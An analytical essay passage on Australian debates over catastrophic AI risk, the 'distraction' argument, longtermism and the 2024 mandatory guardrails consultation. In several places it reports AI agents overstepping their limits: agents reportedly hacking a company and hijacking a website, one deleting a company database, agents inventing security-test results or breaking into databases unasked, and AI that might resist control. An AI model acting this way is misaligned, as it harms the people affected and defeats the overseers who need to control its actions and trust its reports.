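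Leigh replied that uncertainty is a reason to do more, because humanity would have no chance to learn from its failure. He is right that an unknown risk is not a zero risk, but the estimate still matters. In the example above, lowering the estimated chance of death from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million cuts the value of removing the risk from $1.4 trillion to $140 million. An argument for spending regardless of the estimate would apply equally to any imaginable disaster. Uncertainty is a better reason for cheap precautions, especially ones that would be useful anyway, than for very expensive ones.

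Advocates have used opinion polls to show political support, though polls cannot supply the missing probability. Good Ancestors told the New South Wales inquiry that one in five Australians thought AI could cause human extinction within 20 years. Later, the release that accompanied the March 2025 letter, reposted by Journal of Cyber Policy as *AI Leaders Call for Safety Commitments Ahead of the Federal Election*, cited a 2024 survey by University of Queensland researchers. The release described Australians' top priority as "preventing dangerous and catastrophic AI outcomes", a phrase that could cover anything from a fatal error by a medical chatbot to a pandemic.

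### The July 2023 letter

The campaign's first public version of this argument was the open letter to Ed Husic. Mulheron (2023), a report for the radio program The Wire, dates it to 21 July, while the government was taking submissions on its discussion paper. As *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* lists them, the letter made four requests. Husic should:

- recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI;
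- address uncertain but catastrophic risks alongside known ones;
- work with other countries on governing AI;
- support research into AI safety.

The letter's demands were mild. They did not include a moratorium, a licensing system or a limit on computing power, and the word "alongside" suggests that its organisers wanted to widen the existing agenda rather than replace it.

Australians for AI Safety's media release, *Australian AI leaders join global call for safe AI*, was sharper. In it, Greg Sadler said that Husic kept ignoring catastrophic and existential harm and had dismissed such possibilities as "darkly negative". Mulheron repeated the remark and attributed it to the group's spokesperson. Both accounts therefore come from the campaign and are better evidence of how it understood the minister than of what he meant.

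Husic himself was less dismissive on television, though he also avoided the question. On the day the government released its discussion paper, the presenter David Koch read out an international statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Interview with David Koch, Sunrise, Seven Network*, Husic agreed that people were worried about the technology getting ahead of itself. When Koch asked what AI could do, Husic gave Robodebt as his example. Much like human rights advocates, he treated AI as a source of decisions that had already hurt people.

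The release described the signatories as individuals and organisations representing "a cross-section of Australian AI expertise". It named only one signatory, Richard Dazeley, a professor of AI at Deakin University. He wanted regulation to require transparency, and said it was neither safe nor ethical to release more advanced systems before people had the tools to analyse and monitor them. The release also quoted two people from community groups, without saying that they had signed. One of them, Jenna Ong, said she did not know whether AI was an existential risk but wanted "common-sense mitigations just in case". This is the insurance argument, which does not depend on thinking that catastrophe is likely.

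In a comment under the organisers' post, one campaigner predicted that Australia was "essentially certain" to be a sceptical voice in international negotiations if nothing changed. A little over three months later, Australia joined the EU and 27 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, as Technology Decisions' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit* (2023) reported. The declaration acknowledges that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On paper, this met much of the letter's first request and part of its third. The letter may have helped, but the fact that close allies such as the United States and the United Kingdom also signed is probably enough to explain Australia's decision.

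Advocates in Australia were not satisfied with recognition in an international declaration. After the government responded to the Senate committee in April 2026, Hunter Jay, director of the Sydney AI Safety Space, complained in *A Response To The Australian Government's Response To The Senate AI Report* that it was still ignoring physical safety risks. Leigh's lecture on extinction a few weeks later showed that views within the government differed.

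### Good Ancestors' submissions in 2023

Good Ancestors' submission to the federal consultation went further than the letter. According to its own summary, Good Ancestors asked the government to manage existing harms such as misinformation and algorithmic bias, worsening scams, and new dangers such as "rogue AIs". It wanted an Australian laboratory to assess models and build safe ones. It also asked, as a human rights organisation could have, for a legal system that held people accountable for harm caused by AI, so that Australians had access to justice.

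The New South Wales submission, dated 18 October, was much more detailed. Besides AI that people could misuse, Good Ancestors identified three kinds it considered dangerous in themselves. "Toxic" AI has no legitimate purpose, and the charity's example was software that generates fake nude images of real people. "Unpredictable" AI has a useful purpose but can go badly wrong, as when a chatbot reportedly persuaded a man to end his life. "Rogue" AI pursues dangerous goals of its own. The charity proposed that the state build up its ability to handle the first two partly as practice for the third.

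The submission takes present harms seriously but also uses them as early cases of a larger problem, and this affects which harms get attention. Fake nudes and a manipulative chatbot fit well because the danger seems to lie in the system itself. The submission spends little time on cases that fit less well, such as a department using a technically sound system to deny people benefits.

Good Ancestors also questioned a safeguard that human rights advocates rely on. New South Wales expected a person to take responsibility for decisions that AI supported. The charity compared this person to a chess player taking advice from a program. While the program is weak, the player can usefully reject its bad moves. Once it is much stronger than the player, overruling it usually makes things worse, and the player can no longer explain why its moves are good. This argument raises a serious problem for human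 review of technical systems, but it is less convincing for a decision about someone's disability support, because people agree on what counts as winning at chess but not on what makes a decision fair. An applicant can reasonably want a person to hear her case even if the computer makes fewer mistakes.

Good Ancestors wanted developers to share legal liability for what their systems did, and wanted the government to bar the use of new frontier models until developers could show that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely. It said that if self-regulation failed, the government should consider treating breaches of AI rules in elections as crimes comparable to espionage or treason. The charity conceded that its election measures might sound "heavy-handed".

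Good Ancestors also answered two objections that it said federal advisers and officials had made at a public event. One adviser had compared worrying about advanced AI to the Wright brothers planning rules for a Mars colony. Good Ancestors replied that the comparison implied a delay of about 150 years, which few experts would support. A senior public servant had compared AI to a kitchen knife, which is dangerous in some circumstances but needs no special law. The charity replied that knives are not about to become dramatically more capable and that nobody is running experiments to make them autonomous.

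Both replies are good. According to Good Ancestors' paraphrase of its report, the office of Australia's Chief Scientist had placed such risks at least two or five years away and called them hard to forecast. Even on that cautious view, the two years had passed by 2026.

### From extinction to cyber security

Over the next two years, the charity increasingly presented AI risk in terms that particular departments already used. Good Ancestors' *Cyber Security Legislative Package* describes the charity's evidence about threats to computer networks and critical infrastructure, given to a parliamentary intelligence and security inquiry that began in October 2024. The charity emphasised economic growth to Treasury, arguing in its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* that a safety institute would ease public concern and so speed up the adoption of AI, which it said could be worth between $45 billion and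 $600 billion a year by 2030.

The language had changed considerably by the August 2025 submission to Home Affairs, which does not use the word "extinction" and uses "existential" only once, to describe the cyber security risks of losing control of an AI. In 2023 the charity described itself as dedicated to "reducing existential risk and improving the long-term future of humanity", but by 2025 it had dropped the reference to existential risk.

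This is partly because officials writing a cyber security strategy had asked about cyber security. Good Ancestors still warned that AI might copy itself, improve itself or resist attempts to regain control. It also still proposed a global treaty with ceilings on AI capability, which suggests that its concerns went beyond hacking.

The submission focuses on five threats, which the charity had asked 64 experts to assess. Two involve AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. One is the unreliable agent, which fails at its assigned task, for example by inventing the results of a security test. The other is the unauthorised agent, which does things its user never asked for, such as breaking into a database while doing market research.

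| Threat | Experts who thought moderate or greater harm likely within five years | Experts who expected significant or greater harm if it occurred | Experts who rated current measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Unauthorised agents | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 84% |
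| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 93% |

These percentages depend on how the terms were defined. "Likely" meant a chance of at least 55%, and "moderate" harm could mean about nine deaths or $20 million in losses. An expert who expected an AI agent to wipe one large company's records could count towards the 71%. The 18% for loss of control is the share of experts who thought that losing control of an AI would probably cause at least moderate harm, not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

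In the survey, "catastrophic" meant more than 1,000 deaths or $20 billion in losses, and 54% of the experts expected harm on that scale if developers lost control. Because that threshold is far below human extinction, the survey is more useful to a government department but less useful as evidence for existential risk. Good Ancestors ran the survey itself and did not explain in the submission how it had recruited the experts, so the results are best read as the views of 64 informed people.

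Much of the submission covers present harms, mostly crimes and technical failures. Good Ancestors described extortion carried out with an AI coding tool, ransomware sold by someone with only basic programming skills, and an agent that deleted a company's database. It added that people in the civil society groups it spoke to often worried first about scams against older and vulnerable Australians. The submission does not mention algorithmic bias, which Good Ancestors had raised with the federal government two years earlier. A cyber security consultation was not the obvious place to raise it again, but leaving it out brought the charity closer to the security agencies and further from the usual concerns of human rights advocates.

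### A country that builds no frontier models

Australia does not build the most capable models, so a critic can accept every warning and still doubt that Australian action would help. A rule made in Canberra may do nothing to stop an American company from losing control of a system in California. Leigh's economics strengthens this doubt. Protection from extinction benefits every country whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let others pay. Australia would receive only a tiny share of the worldwide benefit from its own spending.

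One reply is that Australia is a customer, and its governments can refuse to buy or allow products whose developers will not test them or accept liability, as Good Ancestors suggested in New South Wales. This might influence a company that wants Australian contracts, but a small market has limited power over a global developer, and almost none over someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model.

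Australia can also vote and speak in international negotiations, which is why the 2023 letter asked for cooperation. Free-riding is a reason to negotiate, because a treaty can make each country's contribution depend on the others'. It is much less certain that Australia could persuade the countries that do build frontier models.

The strongest reply is that Australia already controls some of the defences. Leigh divided the problem into dangerous capability and the capacity to defend against it, and a country can work on the second without building any AI. Synthetic DNA is the clearest case. The federal agriculture department already issues permits to import it, and Good Ancestors asked for those permits to require suppliers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Good Ancestors Policy repeated the request to the Senate committee in 2024, in *Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*.

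Screening would not stop an attacker who worked overseas or made the DNA in Australia. But it is probably cheap, it uses an existing permit system, and it would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a virus. The government could justify it without deciding whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or one in a million.

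## Does warning of extinction distract from present harms?

In 2023 Digital Rights Watch asked officials not to let talk of extinction distract them. This is the distraction argument, the claim that warnings about extinction draw attention, money or law away from harms AI does now. In Australia people often run it together with other objections to the warnings. Four claims are worth separating, because each needs different evidence:

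- Extinction from AI is too unlikely or speculative to guide policy.
- Attention and money are limited, so concern about extinction displaces concern about present harms.
- The warnings serve the companies that build AI.
- The warnings come from a suspect ideology, longtermism.

A warning can be true even if it profits the company that gives it, and it can be false without distracting anyone.

Three of these claims appear in one short essay, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). It was published almost immediately after AI researchers and executives signed the May 2023 statement calling the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, which David Koch later read to Ed Husic on television. Seth Lazar wrote the reply with Jeremy Howard, an Australian AI researcher who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, and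 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. They did not mention longtermism.

### Too speculative to guide policy

Lazar and his co-authors accepted that recent progress might have made it more likely that a future AI would kill everyone, but they objected that other AI risks were as important and much more urgent. They argued that if existing systems or their immediate successors might wipe out humanity, the company leaders who had signed the warning should shut their data centres and hand everything to governments. If the danger instead depended on an unpredictable scientific advance, they thought governments should first deal with harms they could already reduce.

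The dilemma overlooks dangers that are several years away but can still be urgent because preparing for them takes several years. The Australian government took fourteen months to propose mandatory guardrails and then drop them. A company leader might also believe that closing one laboratory would only help a less careful rival, which could be true even though believing it suits the leader's interests.

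Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor have since argued that estimates of the probability of extinction are too unreliable to inform policy.

The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, later asked five Australian experts whether AI poses an existential risk. Three said no and two said yes. Aaron Snoswell, of the Queensland University of Technology, said no because he considers current systems brittle pattern-matchers that cannot be a basis for real intelligence. Niusha Shafiabady, of the Australian Catholic University, said yes because leading models are gaining general abilities, which makes large-scale misuse more likely and weakens human control.

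The others disagreed less than the vote suggests. Seyedali Mirjalili, of Torrens University Australia, answered yes, but he was more worried about people using AI in war and surveillance than about AI taking over. Sarah Vivienne Bentley, of the national science agency CSIRO, answered no because any threat would come from humans. The two differ mainly over whether a disaster people cause with AI counts as a risk from AI. Lazar and his co-authors also thought that a "rogue human" with AI's help would be dangerous much earlier than a rogue AI. Good Ancestors would have little reason to object, since it began its own case with terrorists.

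The fifth expert, Simon Coghlan of the University of Melbourne, answered no. He saw little evidence that a superintelligent AI (one more capable than humans) was coming soon, because language models lack a reliable grasp of logic, facts and concepts. He wrote that a breakthrough might change that, but that nobody should assume one will happen.

Events in 2026 made it harder to dismiss catastrophic risk on the grounds that AI is stupid. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, OpenAI's agents hacked another company and hijacked a public website, which showed that current systems can escape the limits their developers set. An agent can break into a computer without understanding concepts as humans do. Coghlan's tone also changed. In the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, he and Shaanan Cohney wrote that language models had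 become more powerful than even experts expected, and that people worried about catastrophe and those worried about social justice both raised issues "worth pondering". They did not say that extinction had become likely, and they noted that experts still disagree about whether language models are reaching their limits.

Hacking a company is also very far from killing eight billion people. The incidents therefore weaken the objection as a reason to ignore catastrophic risk, which can start at a thousand deaths or a failed power grid, but they do much less to make extinction risk measurable. The title of *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, sums up the usual answer, which is that a possibility needs less support to deserve serious attention when the stakes are enormous. That is a good reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't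 settle how much a government should spend on it.

### Toby Walsh's view over time

Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) has commented on extinction risk from AI for years, and readers who see only the headlines could easily misclassify his views.

Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, he told a Sydney conference of technology managers that machines with the full range of human abilities might be 50 or 100 years away, or might never arrive. CIO's *‘Don’t worry about existential threat AI might pose’* quotes him as saying that the planet had far more pressing problems, such as climate change. UNSW (2018) reported that he chose 2062 as the year when AI would match human intelligence at the Festival of Dangerous Ideas in November 2018. He added that people were already experiencing the risks that seemed far off.

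In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Many Australian researchers signed, but Walsh did not. He told InnovationAus that the signatories had misjudged the danger, which came from AI being "too stupid" rather than too clever. He wanted research to continue and companies to deploy AI carefully, under safety rules that outsiders could audit.

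Walsh (2025) gave his fullest explanation two years later, in *Some tech leaders think AI could outsmart us and wipe out humanity*, which offered three reasons why superintelligence did not greatly concern him. The first was that intelligence brings wisdom and humility. The second was that humanity already has a kind of superintelligence, since no one person knows how to build a nuclear power station but people collectively do. The third was that competition between organisations keeps that collective intelligence in check.

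The first reason is weak, because plenty of clever people are neither wise nor humble, and a machine might have even less reason to be. Competition can also make things worse, and Walsh himself called the incentives to win an AI race worrying. More importantly, he made an exception for "agency", an AI system's ability to act in the world, and that exception covers much of what catastrophic-risk advocates fear. He thought it would be very irresponsible to give AI that kind of power over critical infrastructure, and he was troubled that companies such as OpenAI were already selling agents.

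By February 2026 he was calling Australia dangerously unprepared for AI, according to UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026). That September, after a researcher at Anthropic resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, Walsh ranked five ways it might happen. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* carries the list. From least to most probable, it runs:

1. a method that humans are not clever enough to imagine;
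2. an AI that pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips, at any cost;
3. a bioweapon;
4. a nuclear war;
5. other humans, with AI's help.

One of his weaker reassurances was that a paperclip-making AI would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and protesters. But OpenAI's agents had already broken into a company, so these obstacles would stop only a system that complied with them.

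On bioweapons, he said that viruses that spread easily tend to be less deadly. There are serious exceptions, such as smallpox, and a designed virus need not follow this tendency. His reply also barely addresses catastrophic risk, as opposed to existential risk. Even if he is right that killing everyone would be remarkably hard, a virus that killed one Australian in a hundred would cause about 280,000 deaths.

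Walsh also seems to have become less confident in the controls on mail-order DNA. In 2025 he wrote that they already prevented people from ordering harmful DNA. In 2026 he found it worrying that Stanford researchers had used an AI model to design 16 new viruses, sent the sequences to a mail-order laboratory and received the viruses in test tubes. The experiment does not prove that the controls fail, because suppliers have no reason to block harmless sequences. But Good Ancestors wanted suppliers to screen orders of this sort.

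In Walsh's most probable scenario, AI destroys jobs, spreads misinformation, divides politics and replaces human relationships with artificial ones until society breaks down. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes a more cautious argument, treating present harms as risk factors that make other disasters more likely or harder to handle. For example, misinformation might stop people from taking a vaccine during a pandemic. Walsh goes further and suggests that the breakdown itself could end humanity's ability to survive "at any scale", but he does not explain how unemployment and bad politics would cause this.

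Walsh is therefore sceptical about machines taking over, and he still ended the 2026 article by hoping that readers would not be too worried. But he takes seriously both the risk of AI contributing to a disaster and the case for regulation. He also differs from people who call extinction a distraction, because the route he considers most likely consists largely of present harms. The Australian Human Rights Institute, a university centre, also published the article, as *How would AI actually kill all humans?*

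### Competition for attention and money

Coghlan wrote in The Conversation's poll that overemphasising superintelligent AI could distract people from biased automated decisions, lost jobs and copyright infringement, as well as from climate change.

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, observed that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. If a company moved salaries from one team to the other, that would clearly be displacement. But technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time, so they might have cut those teams anyway.

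In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the editorial's proposal as "sociotechnical" safety, which studies an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. The editorial did not ask anyone to abandon safety research. Lazar is one of the extinction statement's best-known Australian critics, but in November 2023, within six months of rebutting it, he co-organised a workshop at Stanford to bring safety researchers together with researchers who study fairness and accountability (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society quotes him calling the workshop "proof positive" of the value of integration in setting goals such as safety.

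The best direct test of whether extinction warnings distract from present harms is a set of experiments on public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies from 2024 with 10,800 people recruited online, none of whom took part in more than one study. The first included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

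Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats from AI, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

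If existential warnings distract people from other worries, those who read them should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the relevant results. The adjusted p-value indicates how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, after a correction for multiple tests. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
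|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results points towards displacement. In the second study, existential headlines lowered participants' ratings of the impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third study did not reproduce this effect. The headlines did work as warnings, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points out of five in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Even so, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

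These experiments are good but narrow. They measured reactions to a handful of headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. None of the participants was recruited in Australia. A result that is not statistically significant also leaves room for a small effect, so the title somewhat overstates the evidence. Emma Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far when it cites the study as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

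The larger difficulty is that public concern is different from a government's agenda. A survey participant can rate both kinds of danger eight out of ten, but a minister has limited staff and parliamentary time, so drafting one bill may delay another. Ministers also listen to officials, companies, allied governments and lobbyists, who could change the government's priorities without changing the average voter's mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

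The Australian record offers only a rough test of whether warning of extinction distracts from present harms. If it did, rights measures should have stalled because officials were busy with advanced AI. There is little sign of this before late 2026. The changes Parliament made, on sexual deepfakes and automated decisions, addressed present harms. Human rights seem to have competed with economic concerns instead. The government dropped the mandatory guardrails after industry warned about productivity, and the disability insurance bill passed over loud objections because the government wanted to cut the scheme's costs. The bill became law on 20 August 2026, the day both Houses set up their AI committee and several weeks before that September's headlines about extinction.

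By then, ministers were talking about extinction in their speeches. In May 2026, Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026) reported that Andrew Leigh considered rogue AI or an engineered pandemic the most likely ways for humanity to end this century. His lecture, which the article presented as a call for stronger guardrails on the technology industry, would have taken very little of the government's time.

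The November 2026 promise of compulsory duties for frontier developers is a more plausible case of displacement, and an article that month discussed whether the planned rules covered the right risks. But showing displacement would require evidence that officials prioritised this work over a measure they would otherwise have taken up, such as a budget that moved staff from one to the other. The claim about limited government attention therefore has not been refuted, mostly because nobody has tested it properly.

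Private money is a little easier to judge. Good Ancestors' known grants came largely from overseas funders interested in catastrophic or existential risk. Digital Rights Watch probably would not have received that money if Good Ancestors had never existed.

### Whether the warnings serve AI companies

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan pointed out that some people warning about extinction ran the companies building the technology. They argued that the greatest dangers usually come from people who use a technology to gather wealth and power, and that AI executives were in the best position to do so. Rules aimed at a future rogue AI could strengthen those executives further.

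Suppose a government requires a licence to train large models, and each application costs $20 million in testing and legal fees. A company with billions in revenue can pay that, but a university or a new competitor probably cannot. Howard developed this worry later in 2023, arguing that strict licensing would concentrate power in the companies that already had the most.

This is a good reason to read the details of a proposed rule, but a poor one to dismiss the danger, because a company can profit from a true warning. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions critics' claim that talk of extinction attracts investment by making AI look powerful. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and faster development then made more people worry about extinction. The paper adds that companies often talk about immediate harms as well, because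 those harms can damage their brands.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that, within nine hours in September 2026, the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development, even if that reduced growth. This weakens the idea that their warnings are only advertising, since few companies advertise a product by proposing to delay it. Lazar and his co-authors had demanded that executives who believed their own warnings close the data centres. Slowing development goes some way towards that, but it is a much smaller step.

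The companies' motives are still open to suspicion. Homeland Security News Wire pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic's plan also included strict limits on exports of AI chips, which would hold back Chinese rivals. A slowdown that all the leading companies accept could preserve their lead, and endorsing one requires little of a company until somebody slows down.

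The claim fits the Australian campaign less well. Good Ancestors proposed developer liability and a ban on unpredictable frontier models, and the burden of both would fall mainly on large AI companies. A licensing scheme would deserve more suspicion.

### Longtermism

About a week after the Future of Life Institute released its pause letter, an article from the Australian Computer Society traced the letter to longtermism. It described longtermists as people who value hypothetical humans thousands of years from now above anyone alive today. It focused on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has described a surveillance system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. The article also quoted American researchers who said the real problem was companies centralising power and increasing inequality, and it cited Robodebt as an Australian example of harm that required no intelligent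 machine.

Arithmetic shows why the ideology alarms people. The article cites an estimate that $10^{23}$ people could one day live in our part of the universe. Imagine a policy that reduces the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion, or $10^{-15}$. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it saves far less than one life on average. If the $10^{23}$ future people count equally, it saves

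$$10^{23} \times 10^{-15} = 10^{8}$$

or 100 million lives. With numbers like these, almost any sacrifice by living people could seem justified, including constant surveillance.

But the calculation also shows when longtermism is unnecessary. A policy that cut the chance of extinction by one in 1,000 would save, on average, eight million people who are already alive. The estimates that Australian campaigners cite are usually percentages, so their argument depends much more on whether those estimates are right than on how to value the far future. In 2026 the warnings came to depend even less on concern for future generations. According to Walsh's September article, Evan Hubinger, a senior member of Anthropic's staff, put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%, an estimate that matters even to someone who cares only about people alive today.

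The ACS article is also unfair in places. Many longtermists reject the idea that a good enough future justifies any means, and Bostrom's paper explores mass surveillance more than it advocates it. The article said the pause letter "rightly" called for better scrutiny and regulation, so its author disliked the letter's origins but agreed with some of its demands. It also quoted Roger Clarke, a fellow of the society, on a "dangerous distraction", but he was referring to the idea of building humanlike intelligence, which he considered a bad aim for the field. His remark should not be read as a view on whether extinction warnings distract governments.

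Events cannot really refute a claim about where an idea came from. It is still fair to ask whether an organisation's philosophy affects what it would give up. Good Ancestors has links to effective altruism, in which longtermism is influential, and until at least 2023 it said it wanted to improve humanity's long-term future. Its philosophy would matter a great deal if it supported intrusive monitoring for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, but it hardly matters when the proposal is a rule that suppliers must screen for dangerous DNA.

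### Duties that could serve both aims

Catastrophic-risk advocates often reply that reducing present harms and preventing catastrophe require many of the same laws. The critics' proposals partly support this. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wanted institutions that would reduce existing AI risks and also prepare governments for new ones. MINT Lab, which Lazar leads, says in its *Response to Statement on Existential Risk* that the best way to avoid existential risk is to work on better-understood risks from concrete systems.

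Australia could require the developer of a general-purpose model to test it before release, publish the main results, report serious incidents and accept liability for failures it could have prevented. The tests might check whether the model helps someone make a virus and whether it marks down job applicants with foreign names. An incident register could record both a hacking agent and a chatbot that encouraged a suicide. The same inspectors could demand the documents in each case, and a court could decide who was liable without deciding whether AI might cause extinction.

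The overlap has limits. Inspectors with a week to examine a model must divide that time between viruses and discrimination, so the two concerns still compete for attention, though on a smaller scale. The aims can also conflict. A rejected applicant benefits from a detailed explanation of how a system works, while a biosecurity official may want to keep some test results secret.

Many present harms also come from the organisation that uses a system. Testing frontier models would not have helped the people who received Robodebt letters, for example. Rules that covered only developers of the most capable models would not apply to a bank's small credit-scoring program or to a department that uses reliable software to carry out an unfair policy.

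## What counts as high-risk AI: the 2024 guardrails consultation

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed one set of duties, the mandatory guardrails, for both a bank's credit-scoring program and the world's most capable models. The guardrails would apply only to "high-risk" AI, and in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public how the law should define that term. Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, in *Taking responsibility* (2024), counted 275 published submissions by 17 October, less than two weeks after the deadline.

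Officials had drawn on work from both groups of advocates. They cited the Human Rights Commission's 2023 submission as evidence that hiring software had discriminated against women. To support the claim that Australians expect the government to keep AI safe, they cited a University of Queensland survey. Alexander Saeri, who had helped run the 2023 campaign on catastrophic risk, produced the survey with two colleagues. Officials also gave the possibility of "catastrophic harm, such as via weaponisation" as a reason to act early, as governments do with medicines and chemicals. But they wrote that the likelihood and severity of loss of control were unclear because there was little research.

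### The ten guardrails

The duties would fall on developers, who build or adapt AI, and on deployers, who use it to provide a product or service. For high-risk AI, these organisations would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, including a plan for complying with the law;
2. set up a process to identify and reduce risks;
3. protect the system, and manage the quality and origin of its data;
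4. test the model or system, and monitor it once it is in use;
5. make sure people can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell end users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge how the system is used or what it produces;
8. share information about data, models and systems with others in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
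10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks that they have followed the guardrails.

The law firm Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* notes that organisations would do the last of these before putting a system on the market and periodically afterwards.

These are mostly duties to follow a process. A company could fulfil them all and still release a biased system, or skip a step without harming anyone. In the Human Technology Institute's submission, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, Farthing, Perry and colleagues (2024) therefore had reservations about letting people sue over a breach alone. They preferred to let people use a breach to support a legal claim they already had. In their example, a bank buys a credit-scoring tool that is accurate for companies with a turnover above $10 million but makes many mistakes about small ones. A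 small company that the bank wrongly refuses could already argue that the bank had failed to act prudently. Under their proposal, it could support that argument by showing that nobody had done the testing on small businesses that the fourth guardrail would require.

Responsibility would often fall on more than one organisation. Farthing and colleagues recalled that in 2021 the Information Commissioner found that Clearview AI had breached privacy law by collecting people's faces from the web to train its facial recognition tool. The Commissioner also found the Australian Federal Police at fault for how they used the tool, though they had not built it.

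The government offered three ways to legislate the guardrails. Under the first, Parliament would add them to existing laws one field at a time, so a bank might be subject to them under financial services law and a hospital under health law. Under the second, a framework Act would define the terms and guardrails once, and amendments to existing laws would put them into effect. The third was an Australian AI Act that would cover the whole economy and have its own enforceable provisions. The first option suits risks specific to one sector, but it is a poor fit for the developer of a general-purpose model, whose product may be used in banks, hospitals and homes even though the company belongs to none of those sectors.

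### Judging AI by its use

The government proposed two routes to a high-risk rating. One depends on use, meaning what an organisation deploys the system to do, or could foreseeably do with it. A company assessing a use would consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights, under Australian law and the treaties Australia has joined;
- a person's physical or mental health or safety;
- a person's legal position, reputation or something similarly significant;
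- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law.

It would then consider how severe and extensive the harm might be. Officials said this included how likely the harm was and whether the company had already taken steps to reduce it.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave examples from workplaces. A program that reads CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk, because it affects access to work and may discriminate. A rostering program could be high-risk if it ignored employees' caring duties. A program that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be high-risk. Whether facial recognition is high-risk could depend on its use, since unlocking one's own phone is very different from controlling access to a government service.

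The main alternative was a list of high-risk uses, like those in the European Union's AI Act and a Canadian bill. Together, the two lists covered fields such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit and policing. Companies can work out more quickly from a list whether their systems are high-risk, but a list can misclassify systems. Farthing and colleagues compared a hospital tool that manages stationery with a supermarket tool that secretly matches shoppers' faces to their social media profiles. A list that treated every use in health care as high-risk and left out supermarkets would cover the stationery tool but not the face-matching one. They also expected companies to misdescribe their systems' purposes to stay off the list.

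Regulating AI by its use works well when someone chooses a purpose for a system and can foresee whom it will affect. It works poorly when a model has no settled purpose or when users hide theirs. The guardrails did not apply to end users, and a person planning an attack would not complete a risk assessment even if they did. A developer might be able to foresee the attack, but the test then depends on how hard the law expects a company to look for possible misuse that it would rather not find.

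### Judging AI by its capability

The second route was for general-purpose AI. The danger comes from what a model could do, whoever uses it, so the developer has to act before knowing who the users will be. The department argued that by the time a harm became foreseeable, it might be too late to prevent it. Catastrophic-risk advocates had been making a similar argument since 2023.

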